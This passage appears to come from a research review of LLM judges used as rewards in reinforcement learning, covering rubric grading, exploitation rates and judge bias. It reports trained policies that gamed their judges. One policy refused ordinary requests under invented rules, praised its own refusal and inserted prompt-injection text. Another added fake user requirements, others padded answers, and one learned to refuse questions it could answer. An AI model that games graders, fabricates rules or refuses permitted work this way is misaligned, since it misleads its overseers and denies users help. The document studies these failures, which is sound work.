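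A macro-F1 of about 80 is not low for this kind of work, because experts also disagree with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) studied 29,511 cases in which two or more physicians had decided whether a response met a criterion (*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*). The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them, mostly on responses of middling quality, and differences in individual strictness explained little of the variation. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that on the same cases physicians reached a macro-F1 of only 0.672 against one another, while a 31-billion-parameter Gemma judge reached 0.698 against the physicians. These scores are not directly comparable with those of the Scale AI study, which used different criteria and responses.

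### The exploitation rate

A rising reward can come from better answers or from more undeserved credit. Mahmoud and colleagues separate the two by looking only at credit that the policy has recently gained. They compare the policy's responses at two points in training and pick out the criteria that the training judge did not credit at the earlier point but credits at the later one. The panel then grades these criteria. If all three members refuse a criterion, it counts as exploited. The exploitation rate is

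exploitation rate = (newly credited criteria that all three panel members refuse) / (all newly credited criteria)

Suppose the training judge newly credits 20 criteria between two checkpoints (saved copies of the policy). The panel unanimously accepts 8, splits on 3 and unanimously rejects 9, so the exploitation rate is 9/20, or 45%. The three split cases stay in the denominator but don't count as exploited, which makes the measure conservative. The rate excludes criteria that the judge already credited at the earlier checkpoint, so it doesn't mean that 45% of the whole reward is undeserved.

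With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The medical starting points are close to the 36% and 18% calculated above, so the judges' ordinary errors may account for most of the early exploitation. The later 26-point rise with the weak judge in medicine needs another explanation. The policy may have already made the easy improvements, leaving a larger share of errors among the new credits. This could explain part of the rise, but it would not by itself make answers worse.

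In the weak-judge medical run, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, stayed near that level, and had slipped to 0.36 by step 450. By the panel's standard, then, the answers got slightly worse late in training. The weak judge's own reward was highest at the end of the run, so a developer who picked the checkpoint with the highest training reward would have picked one that the panel scored slightly lower than earlier checkpoints.

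To test the policies outside their training data, GPT-4.1 graded their responses to the same 1,000 HealthBench conversations every 50 steps. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and still scored 0.316 at step 450. Each configuration had only one run, so the exact step of the peak means little, but the weak-judge run scored lower at every checkpoint.

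As in OpenAI's study of over-optimisation, random mistakes would not normally explain the fall. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give a formula for how much they slow learning. If a judge accepts a share a of bad work and rejects a share b of good work, and the errors are otherwise random, the training signal shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − a − b

In the medical example, GPT-4o-mini accepts 103 of the 750 criteria that the panel rejects, and it rejects 68 of the 250 that the panel accepts. That gives J = 1 − 0.137 − 0.272, or about 0.59, compared with 0.81 for GPT-OSS-120B. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, plateaus and collapses came mostly from wrong acceptances that the policy could learn to trigger. Both training judges wrongly accept more criteria than they wrongly reject. The imbalance is largest for the weak judge in science, where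 it wrongly accepted more than four times as many criteria as it wrongly rejected.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) supports this account using an exact checker rather than a panel. A program could check the task's rules, so the researchers knew the true reward of every rollout. They trained a four-billion-parameter policy on deliberately degraded versions of the checker. Compared with training on the exact checker, one version that accepted too readily lowered the true reward in every repeat of the run, and a second over-accepting version lowered it further.

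Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge, using larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These policies earned more reward from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

### How the judges went wrong

To find out what the policies were exploiting, the team collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the explanations from both sides and described the training judge's mistake in one sentence, without mentioning the subject matter. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into categories. The mistakes were concentrated in three groups, illustrated below with invented examples.

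Many criteria have several parts, and the judge often gave full credit to responses that met only one. For example, a criterion might require the response to recommend a blood test and explain what the result would change, and the judge would give full credit for the recommendation alone. The grading instructions already required every part to be met for credit, so clearer instructions on this point might not have helped much.

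The judge also gave credit for things that the response only implied. For example, "chest pain with sweating can be a sign of a heart attack" does not meet the criterion of telling the user to call an ambulance. A judge with medical knowledge may fill in the missing advice, but a frightened user may not.

In the third group, the response was on the right topic but made the wrong claim. For example, a criterion might require the response to say that an enzyme lowers the activation energy of a reaction. The response instead says that the enzyme supplies energy to the reaction, which is false, but the judge accepts it because both statements are about enzymes, energy and faster reactions.

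In all three groups, the policy gets the reward for doing less. Under GRPO, a response that names and explains a test has no advantage over one that only names it if the judge credits both. The policy can use the saved words to meet another criterion. People might also disagree on these borderline cases, and counting only unanimous refusals reduces that doubt but does not eliminate it.

### When better judging is not enough

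Even a judge that applied every rubric perfectly could train a policy to write worse answers, because a rubric covers only part of what makes an answer good. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical run with the strong judge. For 500 prompts, the panel compared the final policy's answer with the untrained model's. It preferred the final policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

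In the comparison without a rubric, the panel members also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

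Only completeness improved, and answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Overall quality fell in all four runs, but less with the strong judge. In medicine it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in the best run, science with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

The instructions for the judge without a rubric were not neutral about length. The judge had to rate conciseness and relevance separately, and padding lowers both ratings. It also had to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is sensible for medical advice, but the measured loss might have been smaller with different instructions.

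The result also depends on the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which two judges, without a rubric, compared answers from a trained four-billion-parameter policy with answers from the untrained model. In medicine both judges preferred the untrained model, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%. In science one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%. In creative writing both preferred the trained policy. The reversal is therefore well supported for medical answers but not for every subject.

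### Criteria that reward mentioning things

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the reversal to what the rubrics contain. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things a response should include, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or particular formatting. Only 8.6% went to things it should avoid, such as false statements. The imbalance arises because a rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer, but not all the ways an answer can be wrong, vague or tedious.

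Training shifted the policy toward the more heavily weighted criteria. In the strong-judge medical run, its score on criteria about inclusion rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on criteria about avoidance fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The score for safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Disclaimers are also among the easiest things to add, since a similar sentence about consulting a doctor suits almost any medical question.

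Longer answers contained more false claims, mostly because they contained more claims overall. Among answers to the same prompt, the score on criteria about what to include correlated with the number of claims (0.44) and the number of false claims (0.20), but had almost no correlation with the proportion of claims that were false. At the same error rate, a policy that makes 30 claims per answer still gives the reader three times as many false claims as one that makes 10.

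These are correlations, and the team did not test the effect of changing the rubrics. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) did so in *Eat Your Precision*, using the same base model and medical dataset but a different training judge. They first reproduced the failure. After standard rubric training, answers were almost four times as long, and the trained policy won only 3.1% of comparisons with the untrained model when GPT-5.4 judged without a rubric.

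Giving more weight to the criteria about avoidance raised that figure only to 8.5%. Adding two general criteria to every rubric, one against unnecessary content and one against false content, raised it to 4.3%. One likely reason for the small increase is that each general criterion gets a single yes or no. If all 16 responses to a prompt are padded, they all fail the criterion against unnecessary content, and the policy learns nothing from it.

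What worked was a reward that measured how much of each answer was worth having. Ryu and colleagues split each response into sentences and had the judge decide which were both necessary and correct. With P as the share of such sentences and R as the usual rubric score, the reward in its simplest form was

F = 2PR / (P + R)

An answer that scores 0.8 on the rubric but has only 30% of its sentences worth having gets a combined reward of about 0.44 (2 × 0.8 × 0.3 / 1.1). A tighter answer with 0.6 on both gets 0.6. Policies trained this way won 68.0% of comparisons with the untrained model. Compared with standard rubric training, their answers were less than half as long and their rubric scores were about three points lower. The result supports the view that the standard reward fails to penalise bad content, but it also shows that shifting weight among the existing criteria is not enough to fix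 this.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to summing the criteria. In a sum, a response that misses the decisive piece of advice can make up the lost points by meeting easier criteria. The researchers showed this by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

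They then trained policies and scored them on physician-written criteria that the training reward did not include. The untrained model scored 54.1 and standard rubric training brought it down to 26.0. Grouping the same criteria, word for word, so that a group counted only if the response met all of it, brought the score back up to 34.9. Having the judge give one overall score for the whole list brought it to 36.7. Making answers 42% shorter by limiting their length recovered only one point, so length by itself was not the cause. Changing the way the criteria were combined thus recovered a third or slightly more of the loss, which leaves plenty of room for the explanation that the criteria themselves are incomplete. (Another approach, rubric dropout, leaves out random criteria during training.)

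### A stopping signal that needs no judge

A panel of frontier models is too expensive to consult throughout every run, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. Their measure, the self-internalization gap, is how much the policy's normal behaviour differs from its behaviour when it can see the rubric.

The policy first answers a prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then compute how probable that answer is under the same policy in two situations, with the rubric and without it. Written so that a higher value is better, the gap is

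Δ = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

Δ is normally negative because the answer is less likely when the policy isn't given the rubric. Suppose the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, so Δ is −0.4. If training raises the first average to −1.0 and leaves the second unchanged, Δ rises to −0.2. The policy has become more likely to write, without the rubric, what it would have written with it. Training should stop once Δ begins to fall.

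The measure works only if the answers written with the rubric are good throughout training. This condition held in the weak-judge medical run, where the panel always gave those answers rewards between 0.75 and 0.83, while the policy's normal answers never scored above 0.38. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 when given the rubric, so most of what it lacked was knowledge of the grading criteria.

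In all four runs, Δ rose and fell with the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. In the weak-judge medical runs, Δ peaked at the same step as the panel's reward for the 7-billion and 14-billion policies, and 75 steps earlier for the 32-billion policy. Stopping at the peak of Δ lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the peak of the training judge's reward. The difference is small because the panel's reward fell only slightly after its peak. Growing answer length did not explain the changes in Δ, since answers grew most in the weak-judge runs, where Δ stopped rising and then fell.

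But Δ cannot detect a bad rubric, because it compares the policy with answers written to satisfy that rubric. In the strong-judge medical run, Δ was highest near the end of training, so a developer relying on it would keep going. In the same run, the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts.

Several of the same researchers later used the difference between answers with and without the rubric to train the policy directly. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026), a frozen copy of the model receives the rubric, and the policy learns to match its probabilities token by token. Training uses no judge. Across four models, rubric scores rose by an average of 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. GRPO needed about 1.0 million judge calls for the medical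 prompts and 1.6 million for science. GRPO with a stronger judge sometimes beat the new method, and the scores again came from rubrics, so they don't show whether readers would prefer the answers.

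## Judges that reason before they score

Having a judge write out its reasoning before it gives a score can strengthen it. *J1*, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train judges to do this, produced judges of 8, 32 and 70 billion parameters that set records on several benchmarks. Those benchmarks consist of fixed responses, however, whereas a policy in training keeps changing its responses to suit the judge. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested whether reasoning judges keep their advantage when they are used to train policies. On reading the responses, they found that policies trained with reasoning judges had learned to deceive both the judge used in training and a stronger reference judge. These policies earned high scores from the reference judge, while policies trained with judges that gave only a score did not.

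### One reference judge and its imitators

The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, the strong judge in Scale AI's experiments. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues used these scores to train smaller judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Some learned to output only the score. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning (distillation) and were then trained with reinforcement learning.

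The team trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, against these judges. Throughout training, it scored each policy's responses to a separate set of prompts with both the training judge and the reference judge.

As in OpenAI's study of over-optimisation, comparing the two scores shows where the imitation fails, but not where the reference judge itself is wrong.

The researchers had seen policies try to manipulate the judge in preliminary runs, so they wrote defences into the judge's instructions. They marked where the response began and ended, and told the judge to treat any response crafted to obtain a high score as very poor.

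### Judges that give only a score

Most policies trained with score-only judges eventually earned a 9 from their own judge, but the reference judge gave them low scores by the end of training. With larger judges, the reference scores peaked higher and declined later, but they still declined even with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

Two common remedies also failed to stop the gaming. Liu and colleagues trained the Llama policy against the largest judge with KL penalties of four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, and the policy gamed the judge every time. They also had gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for each prompt and gave the rubrics to the 14-billion-parameter judge, both when training the judge and when using it to train policies. The rubrics brought the judge's scores on fixed responses closer to the reference judge's, but policies still gamed it.

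A larger judge made more difference in Wang (2026), *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, which used school mathematics problems with known answers. Wang trained a policy with half a billion parameters against Qwen2.5 judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The judges answered yes or no without reasoning and did not see the correct answer. At the start, they accepted 45%, 27% and 16% of the policy's wrong answers, in order of increasing size. After 100 to 150 steps, they accepted 99%, 86% and 47%. The policy's accuracy on new problems was 33% before training and 9%, 25% and 33% at step 150, in the same order. Training against the largest judge therefore produced no measurable change in accuracy. Wang's runs lasted only 150 to 250 steps, compared with 1,200 for Liu and colleagues, so a later decline is possible.

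### High scores for refusing to answer

When the judge was a reasoning model with four or eight billion parameters, the reference score rose along with the training score. It rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggested that the policies had learned something new that raised the score.

Liu and colleagues examined more than 100 responses from the Llama policy trained with the four-billion-parameter judge. In all of them, the policy refused an ordinary request, cited a made-up rule against it, and added an assessment that praised the refusal as correct. The responses also contained text made to look as if it came from outside the response, a technique called prompt injection.

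In one published example, a user asks for an essay of at least 350 words about habits to change in order to become successful. The policy refuses, citing a rule it invented. In its written reasoning, the reference judge treats the rule as real, concludes that refusing was right, finds nothing adversarial in the response and awards a 9. Each step follows from the one before, but the first premise came from the response the judge was supposed to check.

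The researchers then tried to fix the judge's instructions by changing their format, content and structure, describing the specific trick, and putting rules in the part of the prompt with the highest authority. gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect the pattern, even though OpenAI had trained it to prioritize instructions by their source and to resist prompt injection.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes models that predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions, also reports self-praise as a form of reward hacking when a judge scores the output. Its developers based part of the reward on a rule-based check that praise could not influence.

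### The deception carries over to Arena-Hard

The refusals might have exploited a peculiarity of gpt-oss-120b, the model used to teach the training judges. To check this, the team tested the Llama policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a widely used benchmark with 500 difficult requests and 250 creative writing prompts. This test used prompts from a different source and a different judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which compared two responses instead of scoring one.

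In creative writing, the policy scored 89.6%, which means that GPT-4.1 preferred its responses to those of the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about nine times out of ten. OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4%, DeepSeek-R1 89.2% and Gemini 2.5 85.2%. Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, almost nine times as large as the policy, scored 36.4%. On the difficult requests, where the baseline was o3-mini, the policy scored only 39.1%, slightly more than Qwen3-32B. These figures include the benchmark's correction for style.

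A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs, did even better, scoring 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult requests, about the same as o3. Without the style correction, the figures were 99.2% and 97.2%. This policy added requirements to the user's request and met them in its own response. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the additions as the user's real requirements and marked down the other response for not meeting them.

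The policies built on the two Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this is due to the choice of starting model. So the transfer to GPT-4.1 is well documented for one starting model and may not be typical. Arena-Hard is still used to evaluate policies trained with judges, for example in *QUBRIC* (2026), with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the evaluator.

### What made the reasoning judges different

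Liu and colleagues varied the reasoning judges' training to see what made them different from score-only judges, and found that reasoning alone did not explain the difference. When Qwen3-4B served as a reasoning judge without further training, the scores it gave rose quickly, but the reference judge's scores improved only a little. Judges trained with reinforcement learning but no distillation led to the same pattern of gaming as score-only judges.

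The amount of reasoning also mattered. Policies trained with the low-effort version of the eight-billion-parameter judge, which wrote about 43 tokens before scoring, reached high training scores fastest and gamed the judge most severely. The reference judge gave higher ratings to policies trained with the medium-effort version, which wrote about 200 tokens, especially the policy built on Qwen2.5. On average, though, it rated them below policies trained with the high-effort version, which wrote 982 tokens.

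The table compares these outcomes with each judge's agreement with the reference judge on fixed responses. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Multiplied by 100, it gives 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Training judge | Agreement | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
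|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.72 | fell |
| 8B, high-effort reasoning | 89.34 | rose to a high level |
| 14B, score only | 87.82 | fell |
| 8B, medium-effort reasoning | 85.99 | higher than with low effort, lower than with high |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 85.99 | same pattern as score only |
| 4B, high-effort reasoning | 85.94 | rose to a high level |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.10 | same pattern as score only |
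| 8B, low-effort reasoning | 79.88 | severe gaming |

Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reference judge's reasoning is essential, and that supervising each step of a judge's reasoning may work better than supervising only the verdict. But the highest scores in this comparison came, at least for the Llama policy, from refusals and self-praise. The ablations therefore show what makes a score carry over from the training judge to the reference judge, but not what makes answers better.

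The same results have a less encouraging explanation. A judge that learns only the reference judge's scores will match it on familiar responses but have its own weaknesses elsewhere, and exploiting those weaknesses does not raise a policy's score from the reference judge. A judge that has also learned to reason like the reference judge may be vulnerable to the same arguments, so a policy that learns to exploit this can also get high scores from the reference judge. The experiments do not settle whether distillation made the judges more robust, passed on the reference judge's weaknesses, or did both.

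### Why agreement on fixed responses missed the problem

The judge with the highest agreement in the table was gamed, while a judge whose agreement was almost four points lower was not, at least by the reference judge's scores. The two four-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed in agreement by less than one point, yet one was gamed and the other was not.

A judge's agreement rate is an average over responses that existed before the policy started training, but reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward exceptions that the judge overrates. Suppose one response in 10,000 contains a trick that the judge rewards. A test set of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of containing no examples of it. A training run of 1,200 steps with at least 1,024 responses per step would produce about 120, even if the policy never changed.

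The policy changes during training. If seven of eight responses to a prompt score 5 and the eighth uses a trick that earns it a 9, GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of about +2.65 and the others about −0.38. The trick becomes more common, the judge rewards it again, and soon most of the responses the judge scores are of a kind that was missing from the test set.

A larger test set would help with this, but not with errors that the training judge and the reference judge share. If both accept an invented rule as a good reason to refuse, the test counts their agreement in the training judge's favour.

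### Later comparisons of judges with and without reasoning

The closest later test found nearly the opposite. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used pairwise Qwen3 judges, some of which reasoned first, to train policies to write stories. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs, but in seven of eight matched settings, the reference judge gave its highest ratings to policies trained with judges that only named a winner. The average difference at the peak was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. In five of the eight settings, the difference was clearly larger than the sampling error of the comparisons.

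This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' results less than it seems to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, and such judges also failed in the earlier study. Raychev and colleagues' main runs also ended after about 460 steps, before the point at which Liu and colleagues saw scores jump.

In both studies, the best-rated policies came from the training judges that most resembled the reference judge. Liu and colleagues used a reference judge that reasons, and the judges that had copied its reasoning did best. The reference judge in the story experiment was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that named a winner without reasoning, and the judges that worked the same way did best. Raychev and colleagues raise the possibility that this resemblance explains their result. When they had a different Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred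 the answer-only side's story in 42, which is too close to half to support either side. In one of the settings, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested a milder form of reasoning. Their judges wrote a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all, and gpt-oss-120b graded the policies. Across 16 combinations of policy, judge and test set, a critique before the verdict gave the best result or tied for it in only three, while a critique after the verdict did so in 12. The team suggests that a weak judge's mistaken critique can lead it to a wrong verdict. Most of the differences were small, however. A critique written after the verdict also cannot inform it, so any benefit must come from the changed instructions or from chance.

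Longer reasoning can also make a judge easier to sway. *SLMJury* (2026) tested judges that were told to adopt various personas. When Phi-4-mini, a small model, could reason for up to 8,192 tokens, telling it to be strict lowered its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% because it began to doubt correct answers. The larger Qwen3-14B, limited to ten tokens, barely changed under any persona. The two models differ in size as well as reasoning length, but the result fits the published refusal example, in which the judge reasoned from a false premise to a confident score.

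### Errors that several judges share

Developers often respond to a vulnerable judge by adding judges from other companies. This works only if the judges make different mistakes. Zhou (2026) tested this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, using mathematics problems whose final answers a program could check. Zhou trained a Qwen3-4B policy on its own verdicts about its answers, and restricted its reasoning so that only about 20% of the answers were correct. This left many wrong answers that could be judged correct.

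Training left the policy's accuracy unchanged, but judges that had played no part in the training accepted more of its wrong answers. The share accepted rose from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 76% to 92% for Google's Gemma-3-12B, and from 57% to 77% for Qwen3-14B. Requiring all three judges to accept an answer still let through 55% of the wrong ones, up from 44%.

When the three judges were used together as the reward, the policy learned to satisfy all of them, and the share of wrong answers that passed the panel rose from 41% to 73%. The share that Qwen3-14B accepted rose from 56% to 85%, though it was not on the panel. The effect was much weaker when the policy could reason freely and answered most problems correctly.

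Zhou also tested whether having the judge solve the problem itself would stop it from accepting wrong answers. Telling the judge to recompute the solution hardly helped, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. Requiring it to write down its own answer before using the policy's cut that to 1.2%, because a judge that starts from the response can carry the response's mistake into its own calculation. This protection is less certain for open-ended requests, since two good essays need not resemble each other, while in mathematics the judge can compare two numbers. Arena-Hard's instructions for difficult requests already tell the judge to write its own answer first, and GPT-4.1 still preferred the pairwise-trained policy's deceptive responses.

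Shared errors can also make a policy refuse questions it could answer, without any deception. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) trained policies to answer factual questions or admit ignorance. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and an admission of ignorance 0.5. Yue and Vance set the Qwen3.5-9B judge to be strict because the policies learned to answer everything under its default setting. On the 750 training questions, the Llama-3.1-8B policy gave 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, and the judge rejected 11 of them.

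That was enough to make the policy refuse, on new questions, to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had previously known, including those of Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire, while it went on naming the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the phrase "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so it had not forgotten the capitals. A majority vote of five judges did no better, because the judges doubted the same answers, and the two policies trained with it stopped naming 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals. Policies trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, continued to name all of them.

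### What this means for models that check other models

The Llama policy passed three checks that a developer might consider independent: the training judge, a much larger reference judge, and a public benchmark scored by a judge from another model family. Reading a few responses or counting refusals of harmless requests would have exposed the problem immediately. Simple counts are not always enough, though. In Yue and Vance's experiment, the policies' overall accuracy and refusal rates looked normal, and the loss showed up only when the researchers examined refusals by type of question.

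Liu and colleagues recommend training judges on adversarial responses, updating their instructions and rubrics, and combining several judges and prompts. They did not test these measures against their policies, and Zhou's results give reason to doubt that combining judges and prompts helps when the judges share a weakness. Liu and colleagues also kept each judge fixed while the policy trained, so their study does not show whether a judge updated on the policy's latest responses would have caught the refusals.

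Newer judges may resist this strategy. The reference judge and GPT-4.1 both date from 2025, and Sonnet 5.5's success on capitals shows that a strong recent judge can avoid at least one error that smaller ones share. For judges that strong, more reasoning may not add much protection. *OSReward* (2026), which tested judges on recordings of models operating computers, found that raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort brought only small gains, and that a vote among the top three judges beat the best one by about a point. The recordings were fixed, so this test has the same limitation as any agreement test.

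Liu and colleagues also did not collect human ratings. A refusal is clearly a poor response to a request for an essay, but ratings would help in judging the responses from the first 700 steps or so, when the reference score was rising slowly and the deceptive strategy was not yet dominant. If people preferred those responses to the untrained model's, a reasoning judge combined with early stopping could still be useful. Otherwise, the reference score was misleading from the start.

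## Whether a more accurate judge trains a better model

Before training, a developer can measure how often each candidate judge agrees with a stronger one and pick the one that agrees most often. Plesner and colleagues tested how well this works by training policies with twelve different judges. Agreement identified the weakest judge but not the best one, and one judge with respectable agreement ruined every policy trained with it. This is partly because reinforcement learning amplifies some of a judge's errors and is unaffected by others.

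### Errors on fixed responses

Pairwise judges often change their verdict when the two responses swap places. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on pairs of summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian, showing each pair in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, their verdicts on the two orders disagreed for 24% to 53% of pairs. They usually favoured the summary placed next to the article in the prompt. The disagreement fell by 44% to 65% when the judges could declare a tie and wrote notes on each summary before deciding.

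Verdicts that change with the order of the answers are also less accurate. The four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) matched the reference answer on 60% to 69% of pairs where their verdicts were stable, but on 47% to 51% of pairs where the order mattered, which is no better than guessing. Some newer models are no steadier. On one set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 142 order-dependent results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 908 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which nearly always favoured the second position.

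Longer responses tend to win, but how often depends on the task. In the Guardian experiment, the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs, although the summaries differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. When Zarei and colleagues kept all summaries close to a tenth of the article's length, the figure fell to 57%. Some of the original preference for longer summaries may have been fair, since they can cover more of the article. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the longer response won only 53.7% of about 149,000 comparisons.

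Many judges also favour text that resembles their own. According to *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge in a medical test ranked its own answers higher than outside judges ranked them, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference within model families, even though no model judged its own output. Candidates from four families of older open models received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the other judges.

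Awuni and colleagues compared different judges on the same candidate to separate family bias from answer quality. With this correction, the Qwen and Yi families both had a lift of 7.6 points from their own judges. Measuring how much each judge favoured its own family over the others had made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased, but only because Qwen wrote stronger answers. Familiarity seems to explain much of the bias. Judges assigned roughly twice the probability per token to text from their own family, and accounting for this reduced the family effect by 61%.

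Judges don't always prefer their own output. Zarei and colleagues found no such preference in gpt-oss-120b, the only model that both wrote and judged their summaries. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged selections of story constraints, which have no prose style to recognise. The preference disappeared when the source of each selection was hidden, but labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, whatever its real source.

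A judge can give different verdicts on identical input. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) repeated the same calls with the model version fixed and random sampling turned off. One judge still gave mixed verdicts on about 21% of items and another on 7.5%. Averaging repeated scores improved accuracy in Lail and Markham's *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), where GPT-5.4 scored four responses to each question. The best response ranked first 71.7% of the time with one score per response and 81.5% with the average of eight. Ties fell from 20.4% to 4.5%, and because the researchers counted every tie as a mistake, having fewer ties may account for much of the gain.

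### Twelve judges and one training recipe

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench. They also trained the largest on PRBench, a collection of legal and financial questions with rubrics written by experts. They used twelve judges, ranging from small open models to xAI's Grok 4.20. Apart from the judge, the training setup stayed the same. It used GRPO with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty, for about 100 steps on HealthBench or 50 on PRBench.

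Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 served as reference judges. The researchers measured how closely each training judge agreed with these models on fixed responses, and averaged the three models' scores to evaluate the finished policies on other tasks. All three agreed on 81.5% of the criteria in one sample, so the standard is uncertain for almost a fifth of them.

The table gives results for eight of the judges on a mix of ordinary and hard HealthBench tasks. Agreement is the F1 score for "met" verdicts, and a dash means there is no completed run.

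| Training judge | Agreement | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 | – | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
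| No training | – | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Grok agreed with the references less often than GPT oss 20B did, but the 8B policy trained with Grok scored 0.09 higher. On the financial questions, GPT oss 120B had an agreement of 0.76 and its policy scored 0.38, while Qwen3 Next 80B had an agreement of 0.66 and its policy scored 0.45. Answer length may explain that reversal. By the end of the GPT oss 120B run, 96% of answers were cut off at the 5,000-token limit, up from 9% at the start. Across the PRBench runs, the share cut off ranged from 35% to 96%.

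*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* supports the claim in its title with two inexpensive ways of choosing a judge for the 8B policy. Always using Gemma 4 26B gave scores an average of 1.0 point below those from the best judge in each setting, and achieved 95% of the possible improvement from training. Using the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy gave scores 2.7 points below the best and achieved 82% of the improvement. But on the mixed HealthBench tasks, this second rule fell 6.2 points short and achieved less than half of the improvement. The result for Gemma 4 26B is also somewhat flattering, because the researchers chose that judge after seeing which policies did well.

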